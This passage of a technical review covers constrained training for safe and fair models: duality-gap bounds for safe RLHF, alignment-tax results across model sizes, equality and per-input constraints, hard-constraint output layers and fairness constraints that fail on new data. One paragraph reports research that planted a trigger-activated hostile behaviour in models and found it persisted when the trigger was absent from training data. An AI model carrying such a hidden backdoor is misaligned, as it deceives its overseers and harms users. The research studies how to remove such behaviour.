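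In the two-reply example, M, β and μ are all 1. If ν is 0.01 and the multipliers are about 0.5, the duality gap is at most about 0.025 and the multipliers differ by at most about 0.22. Average safety could then fall short by up to 0.45. The chatbot trained with no constraint falls short by 0.46, so the guarantee is almost useless at this ν. The guarantee is even weaker for smaller β, because the bound grows with the curvature of the dual function, which Huang and colleagues show is the variance of the safety score divided by β.

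Zhang and colleagues' bound for the one-shot method is tighter, at 0.22 in this example. But the iterative method mostly performed better in their experiments, so the bounds are a poor guide to practical performance.

### Can a transformer approximate every distribution?

Taken literally, the assumption about ν fails for any model of this size. A network with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token prompts, and therefore 2 to the power of 33 trillion different chatbots that answer each prompt with a definite "yes" or a definite "no". Any two of these chatbots give opposite answers to at least one prompt, where their distance is 2, so no network setting can be closer than 1 to both. Because there are far more of these chatbots than network settings, some are at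 a distance of at least 1 from every setting.

ν is therefore at least 1, which also conflicts with another premise. The theorem requires a network whose average h exceeds Mν, but h is never greater than M.

One of the two reasons Zhang and colleagues give for the assumption is that overparameterized language models are universal approximators. But universal approximation results typically show that some sufficiently large network reaches a given accuracy, which doesn't establish that ν is small for a network of a particular size.

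Their second defense is that developers keep aligned models close to the reference model. This is more persuasive because the argument for the bounds needs only a few distributions, the π_λ at the relevant multipliers. A network that starts as the reference model may represent a moderate reweighting of it well. The constraints are also averages, so large errors on rare prompts would matter little. A theorem with this narrower assumption would be easier to believe.

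Even the narrower assumption is uncertain. A language model writes one token at a time, and to follow π_λ exactly it would have to weight each next token by the scores of every possible continuation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes this calculation as intractable. A network can only learn an approximation, and experiments are needed to determine how good that approximation gets as networks grow.

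### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and safety. They set seven limits and scored the results with the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues. The table shows average gains over the reference model on test prompts.

| Required safety gain | Safety gain, iterative | Safety gain, one-shot | Helpfulness gain, iterative | Helpfulness gain, one-shot |
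|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 0.35 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 1.88 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 2.29 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 | 5.23 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 6.50 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 8.73 | 9.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 | 9.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The iterative method met every limit except 4, while the one-shot method met only 8 and 9. The iterative model was also more helpful at every limit. However, its 95% confidence interval for safety lies entirely above the limit only at 5, 8 and 9, so the successes at 3, 6 and 7 could be due to chance. The iterative results for limits 3 and 4 are identical, including the confidence intervals, which may be a copying error. Neither method hit the limits exactly. At 9, the iterative method overshot by 2.4 points and the one-shot method by 0.6.

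In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, with limits on harmlessness and humor. They describe the constraints as generally satisfied. By their reported averages, the model met both limits in 7 of the 14 combinations of limits. In five of the other seven, it missed a single limit by less than 0.1. The largest miss was a humor gain of 0.94 against a required 1.2. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 under one of the loosest pairs of limits and fell by 0.02 under the strictest.

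None of these experiments varies model size, so they don't test the prediction that violations shrink as ν falls. Zhang and colleagues list large models among the cases that need further experiments. They also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, so they searched a much smaller class than the full set of 7-billion-parameter networks.

In the related paper *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) restate the same duality-gap bound and train models of two sizes, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. Each constraint, such as correct formatting or a query that runs, has a required success rate of 95%. The larger model answered more questions correctly, but Chen and colleagues do not compare constraint violations between the two sizes.

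### Methods from 2026

Zhang and colleagues mostly assume that each round of training finds the best network for the current multiplier, although an appendix allows for approximation error. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, drop this assumption and update the network and the multiplier together in small steps. They correct each step with a prediction of the next one to damp the oscillation described earlier. The multiplier's update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous gradient.

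An example with one prompt and two replies shows the difference between the ordinary and corrected updates. The first reply has reward 1 and safety −0.7, and the second has reward 0 and safety 0.3. The reference model gives the first reply a probability of 30%, which is the highest the constraint allows, so the best chatbot is the reference model. The corrected updates converged to it, while the ordinary ones kept oscillating.

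Li and colleagues prove that the final model converges to the exact solution for the ideal class, but only to a neighborhood of the solution for networks. The size of that neighborhood depends on the errors in each update. They attribute these errors to sampling noise and numerical approximation, and expect larger batches to reduce them, so the result gives no separate reason to prefer a larger network. In their test on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the new method met the safety constraint and the ordinary method did worse. They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the size of the advantage under normal settings is unclear.

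Another approach leaves the network unchanged and applies the constraint during generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* estimates the multiplier on a small set of prompts, using the same dual function as the one-shot method. The chatbot then generates several complete replies, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc, where c is the harm score. The network doesn't have to represent π_λ, because the selection step does the reweighting, but the system has to generate extra replies each time.

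The paper treats the multiplier as exact for this procedure, though picking the best of a fixed number of replies only approximates π_λ. For methods that steer the chatbot token by token, it presents the multiplier as a heuristic. With two 3-billion-parameter models, multipliers below the estimated one broke the limit, and higher ones met it but lost more helpfulness than necessary. A check with an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern but did not compare the helpfulness lost at each size. The fine-tuned Safe RLHF model still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

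The evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Huang, Zhang and Li, each with colleagues, all trained the same Alpaca model and used reward and cost models from the Beaver family. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* also uses Beaver models for its scores. Any errors in those scores affect all of this work, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Do larger models give up less?

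Researchers call the loss of ability caused by alignment training the alignment tax. The iterative results above give a rough estimate of it at one model size. Between the limits of 5 and 9, the chatbot gained 5.7 points of safety and lost 2.9 points of helpfulness, or about half a point of helpfulness per point of safety. Repeating this with several sizes from one model family would show whether that ratio falls as models grow. For now, the evidence comes from studies with other designs.

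The classic result is from Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), RLHF lowered the scores of Bai and colleagues' models below about 10 billion parameters on zero-shot tests, whose prompts contain no worked examples, but raised the scores of their 13 and 52 billion parameter models. This suggests that the loss can disappear with size. However, Bai and colleagues did not hold every model to the same safety limit, and they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so some of the gain may have come from the helpfulness training.

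Canale ran a more controlled study that fixed the safety target and the acceptable loss of ability, then measured how much corrective training each model needed. Canale used the same LoRA recipe to train seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each could lose at most 2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Canale then fitted the training compute to a power of the parameter count N. An exponent below 1 means compute grows more slowly than N.

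For risky stated preferences, such as a desire for power, the target was a rate of at most 5% and the exponent was 0.48. On that trend, the largest model, which is 144 times larger than the smallest, needs about 11 times as much compute. Each training example takes more compute in a larger model, so the largest model needs only about one-thirteenth as many examples. For false answers, with a target of at most 10%, the exponent was −0.05, so compute hardly changed with model size. For sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated view, the exponent was 0.89, too close to 1 for Canale to classify.

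These results favor larger models, but the exponents rose toward 1 among the largest ones, so the advantage may not continue beyond 72 billion parameters. The advantage on false answers was also much weaker when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error rate, which suggests that larger models benefited partly from starting closer to the fixed target. All the safety tests were two-choice questions, and the largest model had only one training run in the original design. The study caps the loss on MMLU at 2 points, so it measures how much training a model needs to become safer within that cap, not how much ability it loses.

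Canale also planted a hidden behavior in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that they gave a hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behavior. When the data did not include the trigger, the behavior survived in four of the five models. A violation is not easier to correct in a larger model if the training data never exposes it.

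Studies of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, measure the loss of ability directly. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model lost 7.09% of its reasoning accuracy on average after training on one safety dataset and 30.91% after training on another made up of direct refusals. The refusals also made the model safer than the first dataset did, so part of the difference reflects a higher level of safety. Still, the model lost substantial reasoning accuracy despite being well above the 10-billion-parameter mark in Bai and colleagues' results.

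*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) applied the same safety methods to reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One method reduced accuracy by about 20% across the models. Another reduced it by nearly 10% on both the 14-billion model and one of the 7-billion models, so the larger model had no clear advantage. The models also differ in origin, and the range of sizes is small.

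Other recent studies leave the size question open. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much safety training reduces performance across languages, but tests only the most capable model in each of four families because smaller models follow instructions less reliably outside English. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares many models and finds no consistent relationship between size and safety, but does not measure how much performance they lost to safety training.

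Training method can matter more than model size. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changed the safety data for a 7-billion-parameter model to more closely match what the model would write itself. After training on the revised refusal dataset, the model's average reasoning accuracy was 48.7%, higher than with the original data but below the 57.8% it scored before safety training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that adjusting all the weights reduced reasoning accuracy, while LoRA achieved similar safety with little loss at three model sizes. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model dropped slightly on coding and the 8-billion one on a mathematics test, while the 7-billion model sometimes improved.

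The LoRA result fits poorly with the idea that expressiveness lowers the tax. Full training can reach every model that LoRA can, so by the nesting argument its best reachable model is at least as good. Yet full training produced a worse model than LoRA did. Safety training did little to reward keeping the original reasoning ability, and restricting which weights could change preserved more of that ability than full training did.

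## Equalities, every-input constraints and constraints built into the model

The bounds so far concern upper limits on averages. Stricter rules may require a quantity to equal a target exactly, a limit to hold at almost every input, or certain outputs to be impossible. A richer model class helps less with these rules than with limits on averages, and it does not help at all with making outputs impossible.

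### Equalities

Demographic parity, a common fairness rule, requires a classifier to give positive predictions to every group at the same rate as to the whole population. This rule is an equality, so a model can't satisfy it with a margin, as it can an upper limit. The theorems for upper limits use that margin to keep the multipliers bounded, so they don't cover rules like this one.

In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon consider two ways of rewriting an equality as an upper limit. The first requires the squared deviation from the target to be at most zero. The same models qualify, but there is still no slack because a square is never negative. The second raises the limit to a small number ε, which creates slack, but the multiplier becomes very large.

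For example, suppose we minimize ½w² subject to w = 1. The multiplier for this equality is −1. (Equality multipliers can be negative because a model can miss the target on either side.) If we instead require ½(w − 1)² ≤ ε, the solution falls slightly short of 1. As ε shrinks, the multiplier rises from 9 at w = 0.9 to 99 at w = 0.99 and 999 at w = 0.999. A fixed penalty on the squared deviation has the same drawback, since even a weight of 999 leaves w at 0.999. Barthakur and Chamon prove that the multiplier also grows without limit for systems of linear equations.

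The other way is to replace the equality with a narrow band, which requires the deviation to lie between −ε and ε. In the example, the solution is w = 1 − ε and the multiplier's size is also 1 − ε, which stays bounded as ε shrinks. Barthakur and Chamon warn that very narrow bands can make a problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors have large effects, but the example they cite is the squared version. Their appendix shows that the optimal multipliers for a band never add up to more than those for the exact equality.

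In practice, the width is also hard to choose because its effect on the solution is hard to predict. Barthakur and Chamon trained a logistic regression on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset described earlier, with demographic parity across racial groups. With ε = 0.0001, the multipliers were indistinguishable from those for the exact equality, and the differences between groups were about as small. With ε = 0.01, which lets the rates of two groups differ by up to two percentage points, both the multipliers and the group differences changed noticeably.

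### What capacity does for an equality

The proof for upper limits starts by tightening every limit a little, but equalities have no tighter version. A network close to a function that hits the target will land near the target, on one side or the other, and the proof needs an extra step to get from there to a network that hits it. Barthakur and Chamon bound the difference between the true constrained optimum and the optimum of the relaxed problem on the training sample by

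(1 + ‖λ_ideal‖₁)Mν + M·K·R(ν) + (1 + ‖λ‖₁)ζ

The first term is the usual capacity term, where λ_ideal denotes the multipliers of the ideal problem. In the last term, ζ is the sampling error, which falls with more data but usually rises with capacity. The factor ‖λ‖₁ is the larger of two multiplier totals for the network problem, one for the full distribution and one for the sample.

The multipliers measure how difficult the constraints are to satisfy, and larger multipliers make both errors larger. In another COMPAS experiment, Barthakur and Chamon prescribed the rate of positive predictions directly. About 46% of people in the data reoffended. When the prescribed rate was 50%, training settled after about 400 passes through the data. When it was 90%, training ran more than ten times as long without meeting the stopping condition, and it produced a classifier that gave everyone the same prediction.

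The middle term is new. K is the rate at which the network's outputs change with its weights. R(ν) is the farthest that any network within Mν of the targets can be, in weight space, from a network that hits them all. R can jump. For example, if a model with one weight w satisfies the constraint only at w = 0 but misses by 0.01 at w = 5, then R is at least 5 once the tolerance reaches 0.01.

Barthakur and Chamon conclude that the first two terms vanish as ν goes to zero. The middle term is less certain to vanish if ν falls because the network gets larger, since a larger network has different weights. K and R then both change, and the theorem doesn't show that their product shrinks. The case for capacity is therefore weaker for equalities than for upper limits, whose bound has no such term.

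Instead of slack, the theorem requires models that miss the targets slightly in every combination of directions (above or below each target). Demographic parity can fail this requirement. With two groups of equal size, if one group's rate is two points above the overall rate, the other's must be two points below, so no model can put both above. Dropping one group's constraint fixes this, because the other group's constraint implies it.

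### An experiment with a physical equation

Barthakur and Chamon also trained networks to solve the convection equation, which describes a wave moving at constant speed. They required three average squared errors to equal zero: the errors in the equation, at the boundaries and at the starting time. The standard method adds these errors with fixed weights, here 1, 100 and 100. Their method treats the weights as multipliers and adjusts them during training.

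At a speed of 30, the relative error of the solution fell from 2.46% with fixed weights to 0.62% with multipliers, averaged over five runs. At a speed of 50, it fell from 56.0% to 30.7%, but the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points for both methods, so that improvement could be due to chance.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because squared errors can't go below zero. No network can fall below the target, so the multipliers can only rise during training. The results show that adjustable weights can beat one particular fixed choice of weights. Both methods used the same small network, with four layers of 50 neurons, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of capacity.

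### A multiplier for every input

Requiring a limit to hold at almost every input amounts to a separate constraint for each input, with a separate multiplier. Boero and colleagues write the multiplier as a function λ(z), where z is an input together with its correct output. The Lagrangian becomes

E[loss(z)] + E[λ(z)·violation(z)]

Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model breaks the limit on that example. Training therefore gives more weight to the examples where the limit is hardest to meet.

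The optimal λ(z) is the rate at which the best achievable loss would improve if we relaxed the limit at z, divided by the probability of z. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the data, and relaxing the limit on those prompts by a small amount u would lower the best loss by 0.5u. Then λ is 0.5/0.01 = 50 on those prompts. If they made up half the data and had the same effect on the loss, λ would be 1. A large multiplier therefore marks inputs that strongly affect the solution but rarely appear in a sample.

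### When a sample is not enough

Learning theory usually relies on uniform convergence, which means that sample averages approach the true averages at a known rate for every model in the class at once. This is enough to guarantee learning when training has no constraints, but Boero and colleagues show by example that it is not enough when a constraint must hold at almost every input.

The task is to choose a number θ that minimizes (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the answer is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. A developer with N samples would instead set θ to the smallest x in the sample. Uniform convergence holds because the loss doesn't depend on x and the average violation depends only on the average of x. But the quality of the answer depends on how close the smallest sample is to 0.

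The smallest of N samples from a uniform distribution on [0, 1] is typically about 1/N. Boero and colleagues contrast this with distributions where small values are extremely rare. In one of these, the probability that a sample falls below x is exp(1 − 1/x), so the smallest of N samples is typically about 1/(1 + ln N).

| Samples | Typical smallest x, uniform | Typical smallest x, small values rare |
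|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.07 |

In the second case, a developer would need about 10⁴³ samples to bring the smallest one down to 0.01. The answer still converges to the right one, but other distributions can make convergence arbitrarily slow, so no rate is guaranteed for every distribution.

In both columns, the chosen θ breaks the rule on only about one new input in N. But when small values are rare, the violation can be large. After 100 samples it can reach 0.18, and the loss of about 0.68 looks better than any fully compliant choice could achieve. For a safety limit, a low frequency of violations on new data is therefore weak evidence of how bad the worst ones are.

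The multiplier shows the problem. Relaxing the rule at x = 0 by a small amount u lowers the best loss by about 2u, but x = 0 has probability zero, so the ratio is infinite. Boero and colleagues prove that if the optimal multiplier never exceeds some number γ, the optimal values of the relaxed problem on the sample and on the full distribution differ by at most

2ζ₀ + γζ

where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform-convergence errors for the objective and the constraint. With γ = 50, as for the rare prompts above, the constraint's sampling error counts fifty times over.

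### Capping the multipliers

When the multipliers are too large, Boero and colleagues propose clipping them at a chosen maximum γ. They prove that this is equivalent to relaxing a different problem, in which the model may exceed the limit at input z by an amount u(z), with a penalty of γ|u(z)|. Because this penalty is proportional to the excess, the solution tends to have a large excess on a few inputs and none on the rest. Penalizing the square of the excess would spread it over more inputs in smaller amounts.

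In the same example with x uniform, clipping turns the task into minimizing (θ − 1)² plus γ times the average excess, which is θ²/2. The solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). With γ = 8, θ is 0.2 and the rule fails on the 20% of inputs below 0.2. With γ = 98, θ is 0.02 and the rule fails on 2% of inputs. A lower cap makes the problem easier to learn from a sample but allows more violations.

Clipping can be sensible when the hardest examples are mostly noise. Boero and colleagues fitted polynomials to noisy points from a sine wave, and the clipped version gave a smoother curve that generalized better. Clipping is harder to justify for safety, because it loosens the limit on rare inputs where the limit is hard to meet, and protecting people in such cases is often the reason for having a limit at every input.

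### How a richer class helps at every input

The argument for capacity again depends on averages of functions. The convex hull of a model class contains every weighted average of its members. Boero and colleagues assume that the losses are convex in the model's output, strongly so for the objective, and that optimal multipliers exist. Under these conditions the problem over the convex hull has no duality gap. They then suppose that every function in the hull has a network within ν₀ of it on average and within ν of it at almost every input. The duality gap for networks is at most

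Mν·E[λ(z)] + Mν₀

where λ(z) belongs to a slightly tightened problem, as in the earlier bounds.

ν now measures distance at almost every input. Suppose the nearest network is right on 99% of inputs and off by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Its average error is 0.005, but ν is 0.5. With M = 1 and an average multiplier of 4, the bound is about 2. If the network were within 0.005 everywhere, the bound would be 0.025. Wide enough networks can approximate continuous functions this closely, at least on bounded inputs, but a low average error doesn't show that a particular network does.

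Capacity affects the objective more directly than it affects compliance. If a developer finds the best model that meets the limit on every training example, Boero and colleagues guarantee that it meets the limit on all but a small fraction of new inputs. That fraction depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the class, but not explicitly on ν. A finite sample thus supports a claim about most inputs, whereas the original constraint covered almost all of them.

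As with average constraints, the guarantee for Lagrangian training covers at least one minimizer, but not necessarily the one that training returns. The bound on the returned model's objective also includes an extra term. A developer can calculate this term after training, but the theory doesn't limit its size.

Boero and colleagues tested their method on FLORA-Bench, a collection of coding problems paired with workflows in which several language-model agents work together. They trained a model to predict whether a given workflow would solve a given problem. The model combined a network for processing graphs with a text encoder and was not itself a language model. They first trained it normally, then trained it again with a limit on each example's loss, set at the "third quantile" of the training losses, presumably the 75th percentile.

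The training data contained fewer problems from HumanEval than from the other source, and the ordinary model did worse on them. On HumanEval problems, the constrained model's loss was 8% lower than the ordinary model's and its accuracy was 7.5% higher. The constrained model had fewer examples with very high losses, but also fewer with very low ones. Clipping the multipliers at 5 made the results more consistent across ten runs. The experiment supports using separate multipliers to even out performance, but it tested one architecture and limited prediction error, so it gives no direct evidence about capacity or harm.

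### Moving outputs into the allowed set

The final layer in Min and Azizan's HardNet, described earlier, corrects any output outside the allowed set. For a single linear constraint, a·y ≤ b, the correction has a simple formula:

corrected output = y − a·max(0, a·y − b)/‖a‖²

Suppose a network controls two motors and its outputs must satisfy 3y₁ + 4y₂ ≤ 10. A raw output of (4, 2) gives 20, which is 10 too high. Since a is (3, 4) and ‖a‖² is 25, the layer subtracts (3, 4) × 10/25 = (1.2, 1.6). The corrected output is (2.8, 0.4), which gives exactly 10. A raw output of (1, 1) gives 7 and passes through unchanged. The formula has a gradient almost everywhere, so the developer can train the whole network with the layer in place.

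With several constraints, the layer moves each violated one to its boundary and keeps the values of the satisfied ones unchanged. If we add the rule y₁ ≤ 3, the raw output (4, 2) violates both constraints, so the layer moves it to (3, 0.25), where both hold with equality. The point (2.8, 0.4) also satisfies both and is slightly closer to the raw output, but HardNet can calculate (3, 0.25) without running an optimization for each input. At every input, some output must satisfy all the constraints, and the constraints must be linearly independent, so there can be no more constraints than outputs (a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity count as one).

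Under these conditions, Min and Azizan prove that any network with this layer satisfies the constraints, whatever its size or weights. They also prove that the layer preserves universal approximation, meaning that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some broad class, networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the constraints. The approximation result requires that the set of inputs be closed and bounded, and that the constraints' coefficients vary continuously with the input.

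This is because the correction can't move an output very far from an allowed target. Suppose the right answer in the motor example is (2, 1), which gives exactly 10. The raw output (4, 2) is about 2.24 away from it, and the corrected output (2.8, 0.4) is 1 away. With one constraint, the correction never increases the distance to an allowed point. With several constraints, it can increase the distance, but only by a limited factor, so a network that approximates the target closely before the correction still does so afterward.

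Because the constraints are built into the model, a network with ten neurons satisfies them as fully as one with ten million, though the larger network can come closer to the best allowed function. There is no multiplier to tune and no duality gap to close.

### What built-in compliance costs

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid two obstacles while keeping an objective function low. They used a function h that is positive in the safe region, and required that h never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. The robot must therefore approach the edge of the safe region more and more slowly, and never crosses it. The rate of change of h depends linearly on the steering command, so this requirement is a linear constraint on the network's output.

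They compared HardNet with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty for violations, and DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs in repeated small steps. They also included a conventional controller that takes a command chosen without regard to obstacles and replaces it with the nearest safe one.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 |
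| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |

Full compliance raised HardNet's cost to about 8% above the penalty method's, but it was still 45% below the conventional controller's. In another test, the networks learned a curve from 50 points in the middle of its range, with forbidden regions across the whole range. The penalty method's largest violation was 3.70, worse than the plain network's 3.16, perhaps because the penalty applied only at the training points. HardNet had no violations and the smallest error.

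Similar layers exist for probabilistic forecasts. Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, adjust a forecast so that every outcome drawn from it satisfies the constraint. Suppose a company predicts sales of 60 and 50 in two regions but knows the total must be 100. Splitting the correction evenly gives 55 and 45. If the first forecast has nine times the variance of the second, weighting the correction by variance gives 51 and 49.

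For linear equalities like this one, Utkarsh and colleagues give an exact formula for the corrected mean and spread. Nonlinear equalities have no such formula, so the layer has to solve for the corrected mean numerically, and the corrected distribution is only approximate.

### Rules that have no formula

A chatbot's harm score has no obvious layer of this kind. The robot's rule also began in words, as "don't hit anything," but the researchers could turn it into a linear inequality because they knew the robot's equations of motion and where the obstacles were. Nobody has comparable equations for how a chatbot's reply affects its reader, so nobody can write "do no harm" as a formula over the chatbot's outputs.

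Min and Azizan also describe a version for any convex set, which runs an optimization solver for each output. That wouldn't help much with text, because in a convex set every point between two allowed points is also allowed, and there is no reason to expect this of harmless replies in whatever numerical form a network produces them.

A developer can still build in a rule about a proxy for harm, such as a filter's score. For example, the system could score every finished reply and replace any that exceeds a limit with a fixed refusal. If the refusal passes the filter, the system never returns a reply that the filter rejects, regardless of the chatbot's size and even if someone chose the prompt to cause trouble. The guarantee covers only the score, so a harmful reply that scores within the limit would still reach the user.

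### Why a softmax model rules nothing out

Language models have a built-in constraint of their own. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a final operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

Min and Azizan note that softmax layers already impose a hard constraint, since their outputs are never negative and always add up to one. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a probability greater than zero. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible reply to every prompt also has a probability greater than zero, however large the network is.

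Training can make a forbidden token very unlikely by lowering its score. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a gap of 10 between the scores gives the lower one a probability of about 0.000045, and a gap of 20 gives it about two in a billion. A service that made this choice a billion times would still expect to produce the forbidden token about twice. A more expressive network may be able to create large gaps in the right contexts without disturbing its other predictions, but only an infinite gap would give a probability of zero. (In practice, computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, and many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. That removes some outputs, but not according to whether they are harmful.)

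This affects the strict problem that Dai and colleagues set aside, which required every reply to every prompt to be harmless. If that requirement covers every reply the chatbot could possibly produce, and even one of those is harmful, then no softmax model of any size can satisfy it. The nesting argument doesn't help, because enlarging the class adds only more models that break the rule. A limit on the average harm of the replies to each prompt avoids this difficulty. So does a rule that Boero and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning, which requires the model to give a correct response a probability of at least c on almost every example. A softmax model can satisfy that rule for any c below 1.

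To make an output impossible, a developer has to change how the system computes token probabilities. Masking sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a probability of exactly zero and divides all the probability among the remaining tokens. To block a longer string, the system masks whichever token would complete it. This works well for rules that a program can check as the model generates text, such as the grammar of a database query or a list of banned strings. Masking works equally well for small and large models, but it doesn't stop either from expressing a banned idea in other words.

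## Constraints met on training data and broken on new data

A limit that a model learns from examples may fail on new prompts because the developer has checked it only on a sample, whereas masking a token makes it impossible on every prompt. The sampling gap is the difference between the constraint violation on the training sample and the violation on the distribution the sample was drawn from. Extra capacity can widen this gap, because a network large enough to fit all its training data may automatically satisfy a constraint on that data, and the constraint then stops influencing training.

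### How a perfect fit switches off a constraint

Suppose a bank trains a classifier to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and requires the classifier's error rates for two groups to differ by no more than 2 percentage points. This table uses invented numbers to show what can happen.

| Network | Training error, group A | Training error, group B | Test error, group A | Test error, group B |
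|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no constraint | 10% | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| Small, constrained | 13% | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| Large, no constraint | 0% | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| Large, constrained | 0% | 0% | 6% | 16% |

The constraint narrows the difference between the two groups' error rates on the small network, from 10 points to 2 in training and from 11 to 3 on new applicants. The large network fits every training label, so its training error is zero for both groups with or without the constraint. The difference is then 2 points below the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and training continues as if the constraint weren't there. On new applicants, the large network's error rates differ by 10 points, which is 8 over the limit, although both groups still get fewer errors than they would from the small constrained network.

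Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* that this happens only with constraints that compare errors. Demographic parity compares rates of positive predictions. If 60% of group A repaid their loans and 40% of group B did, a network that fits every label misses parity by 20 percentage points, so the constraint stays active. A limit on a chatbot's average harm score should also stay active if the replies scored during training are newly generated. But if a chatbot learns to copy a fixed set of safe answers, a limit on its errors has no effect once it reproduces them all.

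### A bound with two opposing terms

The 2020 bound of Chamon and colleagues adds a sampling term to the capacity term described earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the optimal value of the relaxed problem on N examples differs from the true constrained optimum by at most

(1 + ‖λ‖₁)Mν + 2B·√([1 + log(4(2N)^d/δ)]/N)

B is the largest value a loss can take. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A richer class has a smaller ν but usually a larger d, so the capacity term falls while the sampling term rises. Chamon and colleagues suggest that simpler models may be better when data are scarce.

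With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the sampling term is about 0.20 for a class with d = 10 and about 2.0 for one with d = 1,000. Losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so a sampling term of 2.0 gives no useful bound. Reducing it to 0.20 with d = 1,000 would take about 1.5 million examples. A network that can fit any labels on its N training inputs has a VC dimension of at least N, so its sampling term stays above 2 for any N.

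This calculation can greatly overstate the risk for modern networks. It holds for every model in the class at once, including models that fit the sample but fail on other data, and training may rarely produce such models. Veldanda and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths without a constraint. Test error rose from 4.74% at width 5 to 5.52% at width 13, just past the point where the networks could fit all the training data, then fell to 4.99% at width 64. Researchers call this pattern double descent. A bound that depends only on VC dimension would keep rising with width.

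A model can have good average accuracy on new data and still violate its constraints there. In the loan example, the large network has the lowest test errors in the table but breaks the limit.

### X-rays and faces

Researchers documented the problem in image classifiers in 2021 and 2022. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They added penalties to the training loss to encourage the network to work equally well for men and women. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

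| Penalty on differences in | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no penalty) | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Average loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| True and false positive rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Rates of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Even without a penalty, the difference on the training data was only 0.002, which left the penalties little to correct. Two of the three penalties produced a larger difference on the test set than training without a penalty did. But the test set contains only 234 images, so chance could account for much of this. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, none of the penalties changed the difference by more than 0.004.

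The face-recognition results are more convincing. Cherepanova and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and found them less accurate for women. They then changed the training objective to require a wider separation between different women's faces. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. On photographs of 1,000 other people, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, because accuracy for women dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%.

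Veldanda and colleagues tested the effect of network size. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where only 6% of blond people are men, and measured how much more often the networks missed blond men than blond women. To narrow this gap, they used MinDiff, a penalty that makes the two groups' score distributions more alike.

At width 5, the strongest penalty reduced the gap from 48.8 points to 37.1, while overall error rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. At width 64, the gap went from 42.5 points to 41.6, well within the margin of error. In an overparameterized network, the training loss reached zero after about 20,000 steps and the gap on the training data vanished at the same time, by the same mechanism as in the loan example.

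### Disparities that move to another group

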